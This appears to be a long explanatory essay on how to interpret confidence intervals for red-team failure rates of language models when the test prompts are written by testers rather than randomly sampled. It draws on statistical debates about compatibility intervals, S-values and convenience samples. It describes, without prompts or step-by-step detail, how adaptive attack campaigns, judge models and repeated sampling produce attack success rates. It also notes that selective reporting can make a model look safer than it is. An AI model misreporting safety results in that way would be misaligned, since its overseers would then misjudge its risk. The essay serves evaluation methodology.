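# What a confidence interval on a red-team failure rate means when the test prompts are not a random sample

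## How red-team failure rates and their intervals are produced

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, so that its developers learn of a weakness before someone exploits it. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, testers mostly do this by sending prompts and reading the responses. A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that anyone can run on any model. Both methods can produce a failure rate, which is the number of test prompts that drew an unacceptable response divided by the total number of test prompts. When the prompts are attacks, researchers call this the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming traditionally gave developers qualitative information about weak spots, and that developers increasingly use it to produce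 numbers.

Developers often report a 95% confidence interval beside the failure rate, a range meant to show how far chance could have moved the result. The usual formula treats the test prompts as random draws from some larger population. Red-teamers instead write, borrow or search for prompts, usually to make the model fail, so it is unclear which rate the interval describes.

### Where the test prompts come from

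*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on red-teaming tools, distinguishes human red-teaming, in which experts write adversarial prompts from their knowledge of a field, from automated red-teaming, in which AI models write them, typically by altering seed prompts. Human red-teamers need not be experts, though. The exercises listed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) include some with professional red-teamers, some with subject specialists and some with paid crowdworkers, and range from fewer than 100 participants to more than 1,000.

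*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) has the best count of how test prompts are produced. It reviews 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. In 70 of them, people wrote the prompts by hand, mostly the researchers who published the dataset. Another 26 were made from templates. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. Language models wrote every prompt in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older ones. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and a model.

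Convenience sampling means using whatever material is at hand. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, not only safety ones, and found that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone and another 27.0% used it in part. Only 7.0% used random sampling for all their items, and those items came from a range of tasks that the designers had defined themselves.

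Unlike these methods, adaptive search does not start with a list of prompts. A person or program sends a prompt and uses the response to write the next one, until the model fails or the attacker stops. Each complete run is called a campaign. The same attacker will usually send different prompts to two models, because the prompts depend partly on each model's responses.

Some developers also test on real user requests. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports tests on challenging requests from the live service and on requests from human red-teamers. Because OpenAI picked out challenging requests from the live service, they are not a cross-section of what users send.

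The public test suites that made failure rates familiar are small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists 520 prompts in AdvBench, 400 in HarmBench and 313 in StrongREJECT. These suites are old for the field but still in use. For example, Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, ran all 400 HarmBench prompts on six models.

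Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is a good example of current practice inside a company. The single-message tests cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages. For the longer conversations, staff experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A new test set on covert influence campaigns has 16 scenarios, each used for 10 conversations.

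### From a response to a failure rate

A judge decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain phrases, or another language model with written instructions. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which covers 31 models, uses three judge models that each label a response safe or unsafe. Refusals count as safe, and instructions or technical details that enable harm count as unsafe. The majority label is final, except that people decide cases with no majority or where a judge flags uncertainty.

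The failure rate depends on what the judge counts as a failure. Anthropic describes its own grading as deliberately conservative. Many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. The wording of the judge's instructions might also matter, even when the definition of harm is fixed. To measure this, Zhang used 12 differently worded judge prompts that share one definition.

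The failure rate also depends on how testers count failures. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response on one attempt and not on the next. Testers may sample one response per prompt and count a failure if it is harmful, or sample many and count a failure if any of them is. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a prompt that succeeds in drawing a harmful response on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. They also took 160 plain harmful requests for which an earlier study, using one response to each, had reported a 31% success rate on the model Llama 2 7B Chat. When they sampled 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting and counted a request as successful if any response was, the rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain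 most of it.

Published figures sometimes leave unclear whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur discusses a disclosure that Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the figure of 4 is a count of prompts. Users receive individual responses, so the share of responses that were harmful matters to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the published numbers.

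The failure rate also depends on how the developer has set up the model. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful single-message requests when reached directly, without standing instructions, and to 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the company's own website, where such instructions accompany every conversation. The failure rates are therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same underlying model.

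### The test distribution and the deployment distribution

A random sample is drawn from a defined population by a chance mechanism that gives every member a known probability of selection. For example, a pollster might draw 400 names by lot from the electoral register. The random draw justifies the pollster's margin of error because it makes it possible to calculate the probability of an unrepresentative sample. Red-team prompts are usually not chosen by chance, and there is usually no defined list of prompts to draw them from.

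The test distribution, Q, is how often each kind of input occurs in the test. By Zhang's tally, 100 of the 400 items in HarmBench concern copyright and 25 concern harassment, so copyright has four times the weight of harassment in Q, a weighting the designers chose. The deployment distribution, P, is how often each kind of input occurs once the model is in use, when most people want help with ordinary things and some are attacking it.

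A failure rate depends on the mix of test prompts as well as on the model. Suppose a model fails on 6 of the 100 copyright items in HarmBench and on none of the other 300. Its failure rate is 1.5%. If the designers had included only 10 copyright items among the 400, the same model's expected failure rate would have been 0.15%.

The interval is calculated from results under Q, but the people who read it, whether users, regulators or the developer's own managers, mostly want to know about P. In the statistical terms that Chouldechova and colleagues use, the observed rate is an estimate, and the quantity it is supposed to estimate is the estimand. Reports seldom include the estimand for a failure rate. Drawing conclusions about P from results under Q also requires a representativeness assumption, which links the two failure rates. The assumption can be strong, for instance that the rates are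 equal, or weak, for instance that the rate under P is no higher. Kaur counts a link of this kind among the conditions for any inference from a test to deployment, separately from having enough prompts.

### How the exact interval is built

If a hypothetical test has 400 prompts and 6 failures, the observed failure rate is 1.5%. The confidence interval consists of every rate between 0 and 100% at which 6 failures would not be surprising.

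Start with a hypothesised rate of 4%. To calculate anything from it one has to add background assumptions, for example that the prompts are independent and that the judge is right. The hypothesised rate and the background assumptions together make up the test model (a statistical model, not the AI model under examination). Under the test model with rate p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

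Pr(k failures) = C(400, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(400 − k)

Here C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 400 prompts fail. If p is 4%, the expected number of failures is 16. Summing the formula over k = 0 to 6 gives a 0.35% probability of 6 or fewer failures.

The P-value is the probability, if the whole test model were correct, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Because a result can be surprisingly low or surprisingly high, the usual exact method doubles the probability in the observed direction, up to a maximum of 1. For a rate of 4%, this gives 0.007. A 95% interval conventionally includes every rate whose P-value is above 0.05.

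| Hypothesised rate | Expected failures in 400 | Probability of a result this extreme in one direction | P-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.6% (6 or more) | 0.033 | rejected |
| 1% | 4 | 21.4% (6 or more) | 0.43 | kept |
| 1.5% | 6 | over 50% in either direction | 1 | kept |
| 3% | 12 | 4.4% (6 or fewer) | 0.087 | kept |
| 4% | 16 | 0.35% (6 or fewer) | 0.007 | rejected |

If one does this for every rate, not just these five, the rates not ruled out run from about 0.55% to 3.24%, which is the exact 95% interval for 6 failures in 400. At its lower end the probability of 6 or more failures is 2.5%, and at its upper end the probability of 6 or fewer is 2.5%. The interval extends further above 1.5% than below it because a rate cannot fall below zero. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson interval, and Kaur obtains 0.33% to 3.09% by the same method for the 4 failures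 in 328 prompts.

"Exact" means only that the method adds up binomial probabilities directly. The common shortcut approximates them with a bell curve and would give 0.31% to 2.69% here, which is noticeably too low at both ends. The "95%" refers to coverage, meaning that if all the assumptions held and someone repeated the whole test many times with fresh prompts, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

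Many researchers report no interval at all. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among those who do report intervals, a popular alternative to the binomial formula is the bootstrap. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies whether a cheaper way of running certain models makes them less safe, uses this method. It draws prompts at random from its own test set, with repeats allowed, to make up to 10,000 new sets of the same size, and takes the interval from the spread of their results. The bootstrap still treats the test prompts as a random sample, and any kind of prompt missing from the test set will be missing from every new set.

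### What the calculation takes for granted

The arithmetic is correct for any 6 failures in 400 prompts, however the prompts were chosen. But calling the result a 95% interval is justified only if the background assumptions hold, and red-team data fit none of them well.

One assumption is that the trials are independent. Prompts from the same template or the same paraphrase tend to fail together, so 400 of them provide less information than 400 unrelated ones. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 400 prompts provide about as much information as 211 independent ones. The Claude Fable 5.1 tests have this structure, with 16 scenarios of 10 conversations each. The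 correction is approximate, and Kaur advises evaluators to model the dependence directly instead of putting the smaller number into the exact formula. Adaptive search breaks independence more thoroughly. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each in response to the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial, because only a fresh campaign by a different operator, or from a different random start, repeats the procedure.

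The calculation also treats every verdict of the judge as correct. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected observed rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. When failures are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. If the true rate is 0.5% and a very good judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, the expected observed rate is 1.45%, or about 6 in 400. The running example could therefore easily have come from a true rate of 0.5%, which its interval excludes. The judge's errors may also be related to the attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study with 50 prompts, some of the attacks used the judge model itself to write prompts or guide their search. The study gives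 this as one of its reasons for reporting success rates without claiming statistical significance.

Selective reporting can make a model's failure rate look lower than it is, and readers can't detect this from the published interval. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 3%. A single test of 400 prompts will show 6 or fewer failures about 4% of the time. If the developer runs ten such tests and publishes the one with the fewest failures, the chance of such a result rises to about 36%. Choosing among judges or ways of counting after seeing the results has a similar effect. The remedy is to commit in advance, as the *SafeStart* researchers did for one prompt set when they fixed their analysis on 28 October 2026, before generating any responses to it.

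Red-teamers violate the remaining assumption, random selection, by design. Evaluators can repair some of the other faults by grouping related prompts, checking the judge against human experts or registering the analysis, but no later analysis can turn hand-picked prompts into a random sample. They can still read the interval as the range of rates compatible with the data given the assumptions, or posit a super-population, an unlimited supply of similar prompts from which these 400 might have come. If the same team wrote another 1,200 prompts in the same way and the total came to 24 failures in 1,600, the exact interval would shrink to about 0.96% to 2.22%, but Q would be no closer to P.

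## The compatibility reading of an interval

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, thinks researchers should rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals". The calculation stays the same, so 6 failures in 400 prompts still give an interval of 0.55% to 3.24%, but the claim is weaker. A compatibility interval shows which failure rates fit the data reasonably well, given the background assumptions. It has no stated probability, 95% or otherwise, of containing the true rate.

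Greenland developed this position with Zad Rafi, of New York University's medical centre, and Valentin Amrhein, a zoologist at the University of Basel. They write mainly about medicine and ecology, where researchers often cannot select or assign their subjects at random. In *Rewriting results in the language of compatibility*, Amrhein and Greenland describe a 95% interval as a summary of many tests, because it includes every hypothesis with a P-value above 0.05. Evaluators already build the exact interval for a failure rate this way, so they can adopt this reading without changing their method.

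### Measuring a P-value in coin tosses

P-values are hard to judge by eye. The gap between 0.90 and 0.9999 is the same size as the gap between 0.0001 and 0.10, but moving across the upper gap makes almost no difference to the evidence and moving across the lower one makes a great deal. Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, therefore convert the P-value p into an S-value:

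s = −log₂(p)

S-values are measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the P-value. Suppose you suspect that a coin favours heads, and you toss it s times and get heads every time. A fair coin does this with probability 1/2^s, which is 1 in 2 for one toss and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. An S-value of 4 means that the result gives as much information against the test model as four heads in four tosses give against a fair coin. The upper gap is 0.15 bits wide and the lower gap is 10 bits wide.

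A P-value of 0.05 corresponds to 4.32 bits. The 95% interval therefore contains the failure rates that, combined with the background assumptions, form a test model with less than 4.32 bits of information against it. Rafi and Greenland think people overrate this cutoff. If half of all patients recover without treatment, four recoveries in four patients would hardly justify recommending a new drug, yet that result has a P-value of 0.0625, close to 0.05. Particle physicists require nearly 22 bits before announcing a discovery.

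Here are the figures for 6 failures in 400 prompts, with the P-values calculated by the exact method:

| Hypothesised failure rate | P-value | S-value in bits | Comparable run of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.033 | 4.9 | about 5 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 1.2 | about 1 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 0 | none |
| 3% | 0.087 | 3.5 | 3 or 4 |
| 5% | 0.0004 | 11.3 | about 11 |

The test provides only 3.5 bits of information against a failure rate of 3%, twice the observed one, which is weak grounds for dismissing it. The evidence against a rate of 5% is much stronger. Rates just above and just below the interval's upper end of 3.24% differ by only a fraction of a bit. For this reason, Rafi and Greenland recommend publishing a table like this one, or a graph over the whole range. *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* proposes choosing the interval by a number of bits instead of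 a percentage. A 3-bit interval is an 87.5% interval, and for 6 failures in 400 it would run from about 0.69% to 2.84%.

Rafi and Greenland's main example shows the problem with treating the end of an interval as a cutoff. A study of women prescribed antidepressants during pregnancy found that their children were diagnosed with autism at a rate 61% higher than other children (a hazard ratio of 1.61), with a 95% interval of 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just included 1, which means no difference, the researchers reported that there was no association. But the data gave 4.31 bits of information against a ratio of 1 and only 1.42 against a ratio of 2, so a doubling fitted the data better than no difference did. Rafi and Greenland also decline to conclude that the drugs caused the increase, because women who take antidepressants differ from women who don't, and the researchers may not have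 adjusted for every difference that matters.

### From the conditional to the unconditional reading

Every figure in the table takes the background assumptions as given. Greenland and Rafi (2021), in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, call this a conditional reading. On this reading, a failure rate of 5% is hard to reconcile with the data if the prompts are a random sample, the results are independent and the judge is correct. An unconditional reading tests the assumptions together with the rate. In a drug study, for example, the conditional reading is that the drug works if the study is valid, while the unconditional reading is that either the drug works or the study is invalid. Greenland and Rafi recommend the unconditional reading, but report that it is the hardest of their recommendations to get across and that some reviewers with strong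 credentials in statistics and philosophy have resisted or misunderstood it.

Suppose a developer believes that its model fails on 0.1% of deployment inputs. The expected number of failures in 400 prompts is then 0.4. Six failures have a P-value of about 0.000008 under that test model, or 17 bits. On the conditional reading, the developer's belief is very hard to maintain. On the unconditional reading, at least one assumption is probably wrong, and the assumptions include the 0.1% rate, random selection of the prompts from deployment inputs, independent results, a correct judge and complete reporting.

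The P-value doesn't help in choosing among them. Anyone who knows how red-teaming works will doubt the assumption of random selection, because the testers wrote the prompts to make the model fail. They may also doubt the judge, since wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable responses would by itself produce about 4 of the 6 failures. Both suspicions come from knowledge of the test procedure, not from the statistics. Greenland and Rafi make the same point with the physicists who reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. The false assumption in the physicists' test model was that their equipment was working properly.

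A high P-value is no more conclusive. If the true failure rate on the test prompts is 3% and the judge misses half of the failures, the expected count is again 6. A test model that assumes a 1.5% rate and a perfect judge would then typically get a high P-value even though both assumptions are wrong, because the two errors cancel out.

Greenland (2023), in *Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities*, compares the unconditional reading to reporting what a clock shows. "My clock says it's 4pm" is true even if the clock is wrong, whereas "it is 4pm" depends on the clock being right. People usually say the shorter sentence, which is harmless unless the clock is wrong enough to matter.

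A report that took the conditional reading could print this sentence about the running example:

*If the 400 prompts were independent random draws from the inputs that users send, and the judge made no errors, then failure rates from 0.55% to 3.24% would be highly compatible with the 6 failures we observed (P > 0.05 for each).*

An unconditional version is longer:

*We observed 6 failures in 400 prompts. This gives less than 4.32 bits of information against any model that combines a failure rate between 0.55% and 3.24% with random selection of the prompts from deployment inputs, independent results, an error-free judge and complete reporting. It does not show that any of these assumptions is true, and our testers did not in fact select the prompts at random.*

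The final clause goes a little beyond Greenland and Rafi's usual case, medical research, where the background assumptions are mostly doubtful. In red-teaming, the assumption of random selection is known to be false. However, *There are natural scores* (2021), Greenland's comment on a paper by the statistician Glenn Shafer, extends the unconditional view to surveys with nonrandom selection, which are the most similar case to a hand-written prompt set. Greenland also allows that a model known to be wrong can still be useful as an approximation. For a failure rate, the approximation would be good if the test prompts caused failures about as often as deployment inputs do, but there is little reason to expect that of prompts designed as attacks.

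### Why they set coverage aside

Greenland and Rafi call a 95% interval with doubtful assumptions an "overconfidence" interval. Nobody can vouch for 95% coverage without vouching for the assumptions, so readers who rely on that coverage will be too confident.

Suppose a model fails on 1.5% of the kind of prompt its testers write and on 0.7% of the inputs its users send, and the test is otherwise perfect. With 400 prompts, the "95%" interval would contain the 0.7% deployment rate about 61% of the time. With 1,600 prompts, it would do so only about 13% of the time, because the interval narrows around 1.5%. Greenland warns about the same effect in very large medical data sets, where even a modest bias makes a narrow interval likely to exclude the true value.

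Coverage can fall short in randomised trials too. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, cites an analysis of 23,551 trials. Among results with P-values between 0.001 and 0.05, roughly one in ten of the 95% intervals missed the true effect, because estimates selected for significance tend to be too large.

The compatibility reading avoids this problem because it is not a claim about repeated tests. Whatever the testers did, the rates from 0.55% to 3.24% are the ones with P-values above 0.05 under the stated assumptions. Amrhein and Greenland recommend using intervals to give a sense of the noise in an estimate, which is close to a more modest reading of the interval as a measure of random error alone. Greenland and Rafi reject that reading as a substitute for the unconditional one, because a false assumption can distort the estimate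 of noise as well. This happens with red-team data, where related prompts make the interval too narrow even as a measure of random error.

### Gelman's case for "uncertainty interval"

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, also dislikes the name "confidence interval" but wants to replace it with "uncertainty interval". He and Greenland debated the name in *Are confidence intervals better termed "uncertainty intervals"?*, published in the British Medical Journal in September 2019.

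Gelman objects to the word "confidence" partly because it encourages people to think that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. He also finds "uncertainty interval" more natural because a wider interval means more uncertainty and less confidence. He adds that statisticians carry uncertainty through from a model's parameters to its predictions, so the same word can describe both. Above all, he thinks the most legitimate purpose of an interval is to express uncertainty. Where the classical formula does that badly, he would use a Bayesian or machine-learning method.

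Greenland answers that "uncertainty interval" is misleading in the same way as "confidence interval". Both terms suggest that the interval accounts for all the important uncertainty, but the usual formula leaves out selection bias, measurement error and every other fault in the study. He calls this "uncertainty laundering", a phrase he borrows from Gelman.

Gelman and Greenland agree on more than their debate suggests. Gelman notes that false assumptions can put the true value outside the interval, as he found with US election polls. His term, "uncertainty interval", describes what an interval should achieve, while Greenland's "compatibility interval" describes what the standard formula produces. Greenland's term fits a red-team failure rate better. A true uncertainty interval would have to include doubt about how attacks written by testers relate to what users send, and the exact interval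 for 6 in 400 includes none. Statisticians can add this doubt through quantitative bias analysis, but the result is a different and usually wider interval.

In *Change the range not the language on confidence intervals*, a February 2026 discussion on the Datamethods forum, Greenland rejected the compromise of saying that the interval captures uncertainty "given the model". He wrote that his professors gave him that answer half a century ago, and that it did nothing to stop researchers from treating these intervals as if they covered all uncertainty. He then promoted bias analysis, but concluded that it demanded too much effort and skill from most researchers, so he fell back on the compatibility reading.

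### Whether a new name changes anything

Some critics doubt that new terms will prevent misreadings when earlier warnings did not. In the comments on *We should only let data speak for themselves when they have learned*, a post on Gelman's blog, one reader complained of a "euphemism treadmill". "Compatibility" is also misleading, because it implies that values outside the interval are incompatible with the data and can be ruled out. In another comment, a reader predicted that researchers would start to publish results "incompatible with zero" instead of "significantly different from zero".

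Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, reports that some publications now call values inside the interval compatible and values outside it incompatible, which reproduces the old division between accepted and rejected hypotheses. A red-team report could make the same mistake by calling a failure rate of 3.3% "incompatible" with its results.

There is also very little evidence that the reform works. Rafi and Greenland admitted in their original paper that hardly any data showed that their proposals, or anyone else's, improved how researchers report results. They had only encouraging, informal impressions from classrooms. In his 2026 forum post, Greenland still described the proposals as lacking experimental evidence.

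Adoption has been slow as well. In *Statistical tests in five random research papers of 2024*, the statistician Christian Hennig describes looking at the five newest papers in the journal *Scientific Reports* in May 2024. Four used statistical tests, and none used S-values or any other proposed alternative. He acknowledges that five papers are only an anecdote, but Patra and Jha describe a similar pattern on a large scale. The proportion of biomedical papers with at least one P-value of 0.05 or less has stayed between 94% and 98% since 1998. S-values have gained some users. *Interpreting statistical evidence with S values* (Huber, 2025), for example, applies them to clinical trials of a way of managing patients' circulation.

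Hennig welcomes new ways of expressing evidence and thinks some are useful alongside P-values, but he is fairly sure that replacing P-values with another single number will not help. The errors he found, such as treating paired measurements as independent, would spoil an analysis under any method. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who does not see why hand-written attacks differ from user requests will not learn this from a column of S-values. The unconditional sentence might do more good than the S-value, because whoever writes it has to list the assumptions. That is a guess, but evaluators could easily test it by showing two versions of a red-team report to the people who make release decisions and asking them what the deployment rate is.

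### What one count can test

A more practical complaint is that the unconditional reading gives too little information to be useful. In the comments on his blog, Gelman asked what people are supposed to do with a compatibility interval. A very narrow one could be good news, because the study has estimated the parameter precisely, or bad news, because hardly any value fits the data. In some statistical problems the interval can be empty. According to a reply to him, the interval is indeed ambiguous. A narrow one shows only that few members of the assumed family of models fit well, and an empty one shows that the whole family is unsuitable.

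Greenland and Rafi say that this limit is intentional. High compatibility means that the test did not detect a violation of the assumptions, but one may still exist. They add that neither reading is enough for a decision, which also requires judging costs.

This is a fair defence of modesty, but it depends on the test being able to detect a violated assumption, and a single failure count cannot show whether the test prompts are representative. Suppose three models each have a failure rate of 1.5% under Q, but their rates in deployment, under P, are 0.01%, 1.5% and 10%. The probability of seeing exactly 6 failures in 400 test prompts is about 16% for all three, because the count depends on the rate under Q. The rate under P enters the calculation only because the analyst has assumed that the two rates are equal.

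The interval is also never empty, so testers can't rely on an empty interval as a sign that something is wrong. Whatever number of failures they observe, that number divided by 400 is a rate with a P-value of 1. Greenland points out in *Change the range not the language on confidence intervals* that any model with enough free parameters to match the data perfectly gets a P-value of 1, even if it is absurd. Matching a single count takes only one free parameter, which here is the unknown failure rate. The family of test models behind the interval therefore always contains a perfect fit, whether the prompts were sampled at random or chosen deliberately.

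The count is evidence about whether the test prompts are representative when other evidence fixes the rate under P. In the earlier example, the developer believed that the deployment rate was 0.1%. If that belief came from a careful random sample of real conversations, the 17 bits would be strong evidence that the test prompts do not resemble deployment inputs. But then the developer would already know the deployment rate and would not need the red-team interval to estimate it.

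More detailed results can expose other faulty assumptions. Suppose the 400 prompts come from 20 templates with 20 prompts each, and all 6 failures come from the same template. If prompts failed independently and with equal probability, the chance of all 6 failures landing in one template would be about 1 in 7 million, or 23 bits. The total of 6 doesn't show this clustering. Greenland illustrates the general point with trousers, which can fit your leg length but not your waist. In a more technical example, the same observation has a P-value of 1 by one measure of fit and 0.08 by another. For a red-team test, a breakdown by template can cast doubt on independence and on a uniform failure rate, but it can't show how often users send prompts like those in the templates.

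Greenland and Rafi accept that some assumptions are untestable even with the full data and complete details of how researchers collected them. Their example is a hidden difference between the groups in a medical study. Representativeness is also untestable when the only data come from the test. The unconditional sentence is accurate when it names random selection as part of the test model, but a reader could easily conclude that the 400 prompts had tested whether selection was random. A report should add that the count had no power to detect nonrandom selection.

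### From compatibility to acceptability

In *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025), Alessandro Rovetta, who supports the compatibility approach, tries to separate what a statistical model implies from what people decide about it. Rovetta starts by observing that a model never strictly contradicts a result it allows. A model with a failure rate of 5% allows 6 failures in 400 prompts, just as a fair coin allows ten heads in a row. Whether a P-value is low enough to count as a conflict is a human judgement that depends on what the analyst knows about the source of the data and on the consequences of being wrong.

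In his March 2026 paper, Rovetta calls this judgement "acceptability". Compatibility is how well the data agree with a model's predictions. Acceptability is whether the analyst is willing to keep using the model for a particular purpose, given the S-value, the quality of the data, the plausibility of the assumptions and the consequences of error. He used to describe the S-value as information against the model, but now corrects this to information against the model's acceptability.

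He uses a metal detector to show that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Missing a gun is much worse than searching an innocent person, so a weak signal is enough to justify a search. Similarly, 4 bits might be enough to dismiss the hypothesis that a drug causes more headaches, but not the hypothesis that it causes life-threatening allergic reactions. A red-team evaluator should likewise read the table for 6 in 400 differently for different kinds of failure. A failure rate of 3% has 3.5 bits against it whether the failures are rude remarks or instructions for making a weapon, but an evaluator could reasonably set the 3% aside for rude remarks and keep planning for it for weapons instructions.

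Rovetta's distinction is helpful, but it relies heavily on the analyst's judgement, which is affected by their competence, intentions and values. In red-teaming, the analyst often works for the company that wants to release the model. For individual studies, Rovetta gives more cautious advice: mostly describe how the data relate to the hypotheses, and wait for evidence from several sources before judging acceptability. A developer could follow this by publishing the count, the table and a full account of how its testers chose the prompts.

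In Patra and Jha's framework, repeated checking of the data and selective reporting can destroy the guarantee behind an interval, but sampling rarely does. Sampling mainly determines which population the result applies to. On that view, the interval for 6 in 400 could keep its 95% coverage, but for a population other than deployment inputs. This is right for a random sample from the wrong population, such as last year's users. But prompts that people wrote or searched for are not a random sample from any population, unless someone defines one and argues that the prompts behave as if they came from it. Without that argument, there is no population for the coverage to apply to, and some statisticians would report no interval.

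## The view that no interval belongs on a non-random sample

A standard error measures how much a result would vary if someone repeated the random process that produced it. Without a random process, there is no such variation for a standard error or a confidence interval to describe. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, argue this about criminology, where researchers often study whichever prison or police records they can get. The standard formulas require random sampling as "a matter of mathematical necessity". Anyone who applies them to a convenience sample is therefore making a factual claim about how the data arose, which Berk and Freedman think is usually unrealistic.

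Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, extend the argument to economics and the social sciences. An interval depends on a sampling distribution, which is the spread of results over all the samples a random procedure could have drawn. Without random sampling there is no such distribution, and assuming a random draw does not create one. Hirschauer and colleagues advise researchers with uncorrected convenience samples to say so and to publish only descriptive statistics. Researchers may still generalise, but they must do so by scientific argument, without P-values. A red-team report that followed this advice would state that 6 of 400 prompts failed, describe the prompts, and print no interval.

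A 1936 election poll shows how misleading an interval on a non-random sample can be. The magazine Literary Digest surveyed more than 10 million Americans, received 2.4 million answers, and predicted that Alfred Landon would win the presidency with 57% of the vote (Zhao, 2020, *Sample representation in the social sciences*). He got 38%, so the poll was off by 19 percentage points, while the usual formula gives it a margin of error of about 0.06 points. The formula covers only chance differences between random samples, which are tiny with 2.4 million answers. It leaves out the difference between the people who answered and the people who voted. Red-team prompts are arguably a worse case, because red-teamers choose prompts that they expect to make the model fail, whereas the magazine did not choose respondents for the answers it expected.

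### Three ways to treat the data

Berk and Freedman imagine a researcher who asks the women in a shelter for abuse victims whether they want restraining orders. They describe three ways to handle the uncertainty in the resulting percentage.

The researcher can treat the current residents as the whole population, which leaves no sampling error and no need for an interval. Hirschauer and colleagues formalize this by multiplying the variance by 1 − n/N, where n is the sample size and N the population size. Sampling half the population cuts the standard error by 29.3%, and sampling all of it cuts the standard error to zero. The percentage measured among the current residents is useful for planning services for these women, but it supports no conclusion about future residents or other shelters. Similarly, a developer who only wants to repair the six failures needs their transcripts but no interval.

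The researcher can instead name a real population, such as everyone who stayed in the area's shelters over the past 12 months, and assume that the current residents are a random sample from it. Berk and Freedman list reasons why they are not. Family violence is seasonal and gets worse around Christmas. Shelters have different admission policies. Staff who have had trouble with one resident may turn similar women away, so one admission affects the next. The red-team equivalent is to treat the 400 prompts as a random draw from last month's user inputs. Those inputs are a real population, but nobody drew the prompts from them. Weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection only if the researcher knows what the chances were, and it cannot correct for the absence of inputs that had no chance of entering the test, such as an ordinary request for a recipe.

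Finally, the researcher can imagine both the population and the random draw from it. The population might be all the residents that the social causes of domestic violence could have produced. Nobody could study this population even with unlimited money, and it is defined circularly, as whatever population would make the data a random sample. Berk and Freedman comment that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". In red-teaming, the imaginary population would be all the prompts that the testers might have written. Berk and Freedman allow that a researcher could justify the inference by specifying the process that generated the data and explaining why it would produce the equivalent of a random sample, but they doubt that anyone could do this for the shelter.

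If a red-team report gives an interval without stating the estimand, readers have to guess which of these populations the interval describes. Most will probably assume it describes real user inputs.

### Dependence between prompts in adaptive testing

Even if we accept that the sample comes from some population, the formula still assumes that the results are independent. Berk and Freedman use a simulation to show how much a mild violation of independence matters. In it, a probation officer checks a series of people and cites some of them for breaking the rules. Each citation makes the officer more suspicious, so the chance of citing the next person is 50% after a citation and 10% after a case without one. In the long run, the officer cites about 17% of people.

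Suppose the officer cites 17 people in 100 cases. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 100), or 0.038. Berk and Freedman found by simulation that the correct value is 0.058, about 50% higher. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual formula would therefore contain the true rate only about 80% of the time. The 100 cases provide roughly as much information as 43 independent ones.

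Adaptive red-teaming creates the same kind of dependence. When a prompt works, the tester usually tries variations on it, which are more likely to work than a fresh idea. The tester often drops an approach after a refusal and starts again with a low chance of success. Automated attackers that build new prompts from their most successful earlier ones follow this pattern systematically. In the officer's cases, the correlation between one result and the next is 0.4. If an adaptive campaign of 400 prompts with 6 failures had the same correlation, the standard error of its failure rate would rise from 0.61 to about 0.93 percentage points.

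The dependence can also be hard to detect. In another simulation, the officer is guided by whichever of the last four cases is most like the current one. The correct standard error is now 0.062, but the correlation between consecutive cases is only about 0.12. In 100 independent cases, chance often produces a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, so an analyst would probably miss the dependence. A human red-teamer remembers more than four prompts, and may reuse tricks that worked on other models months earlier.

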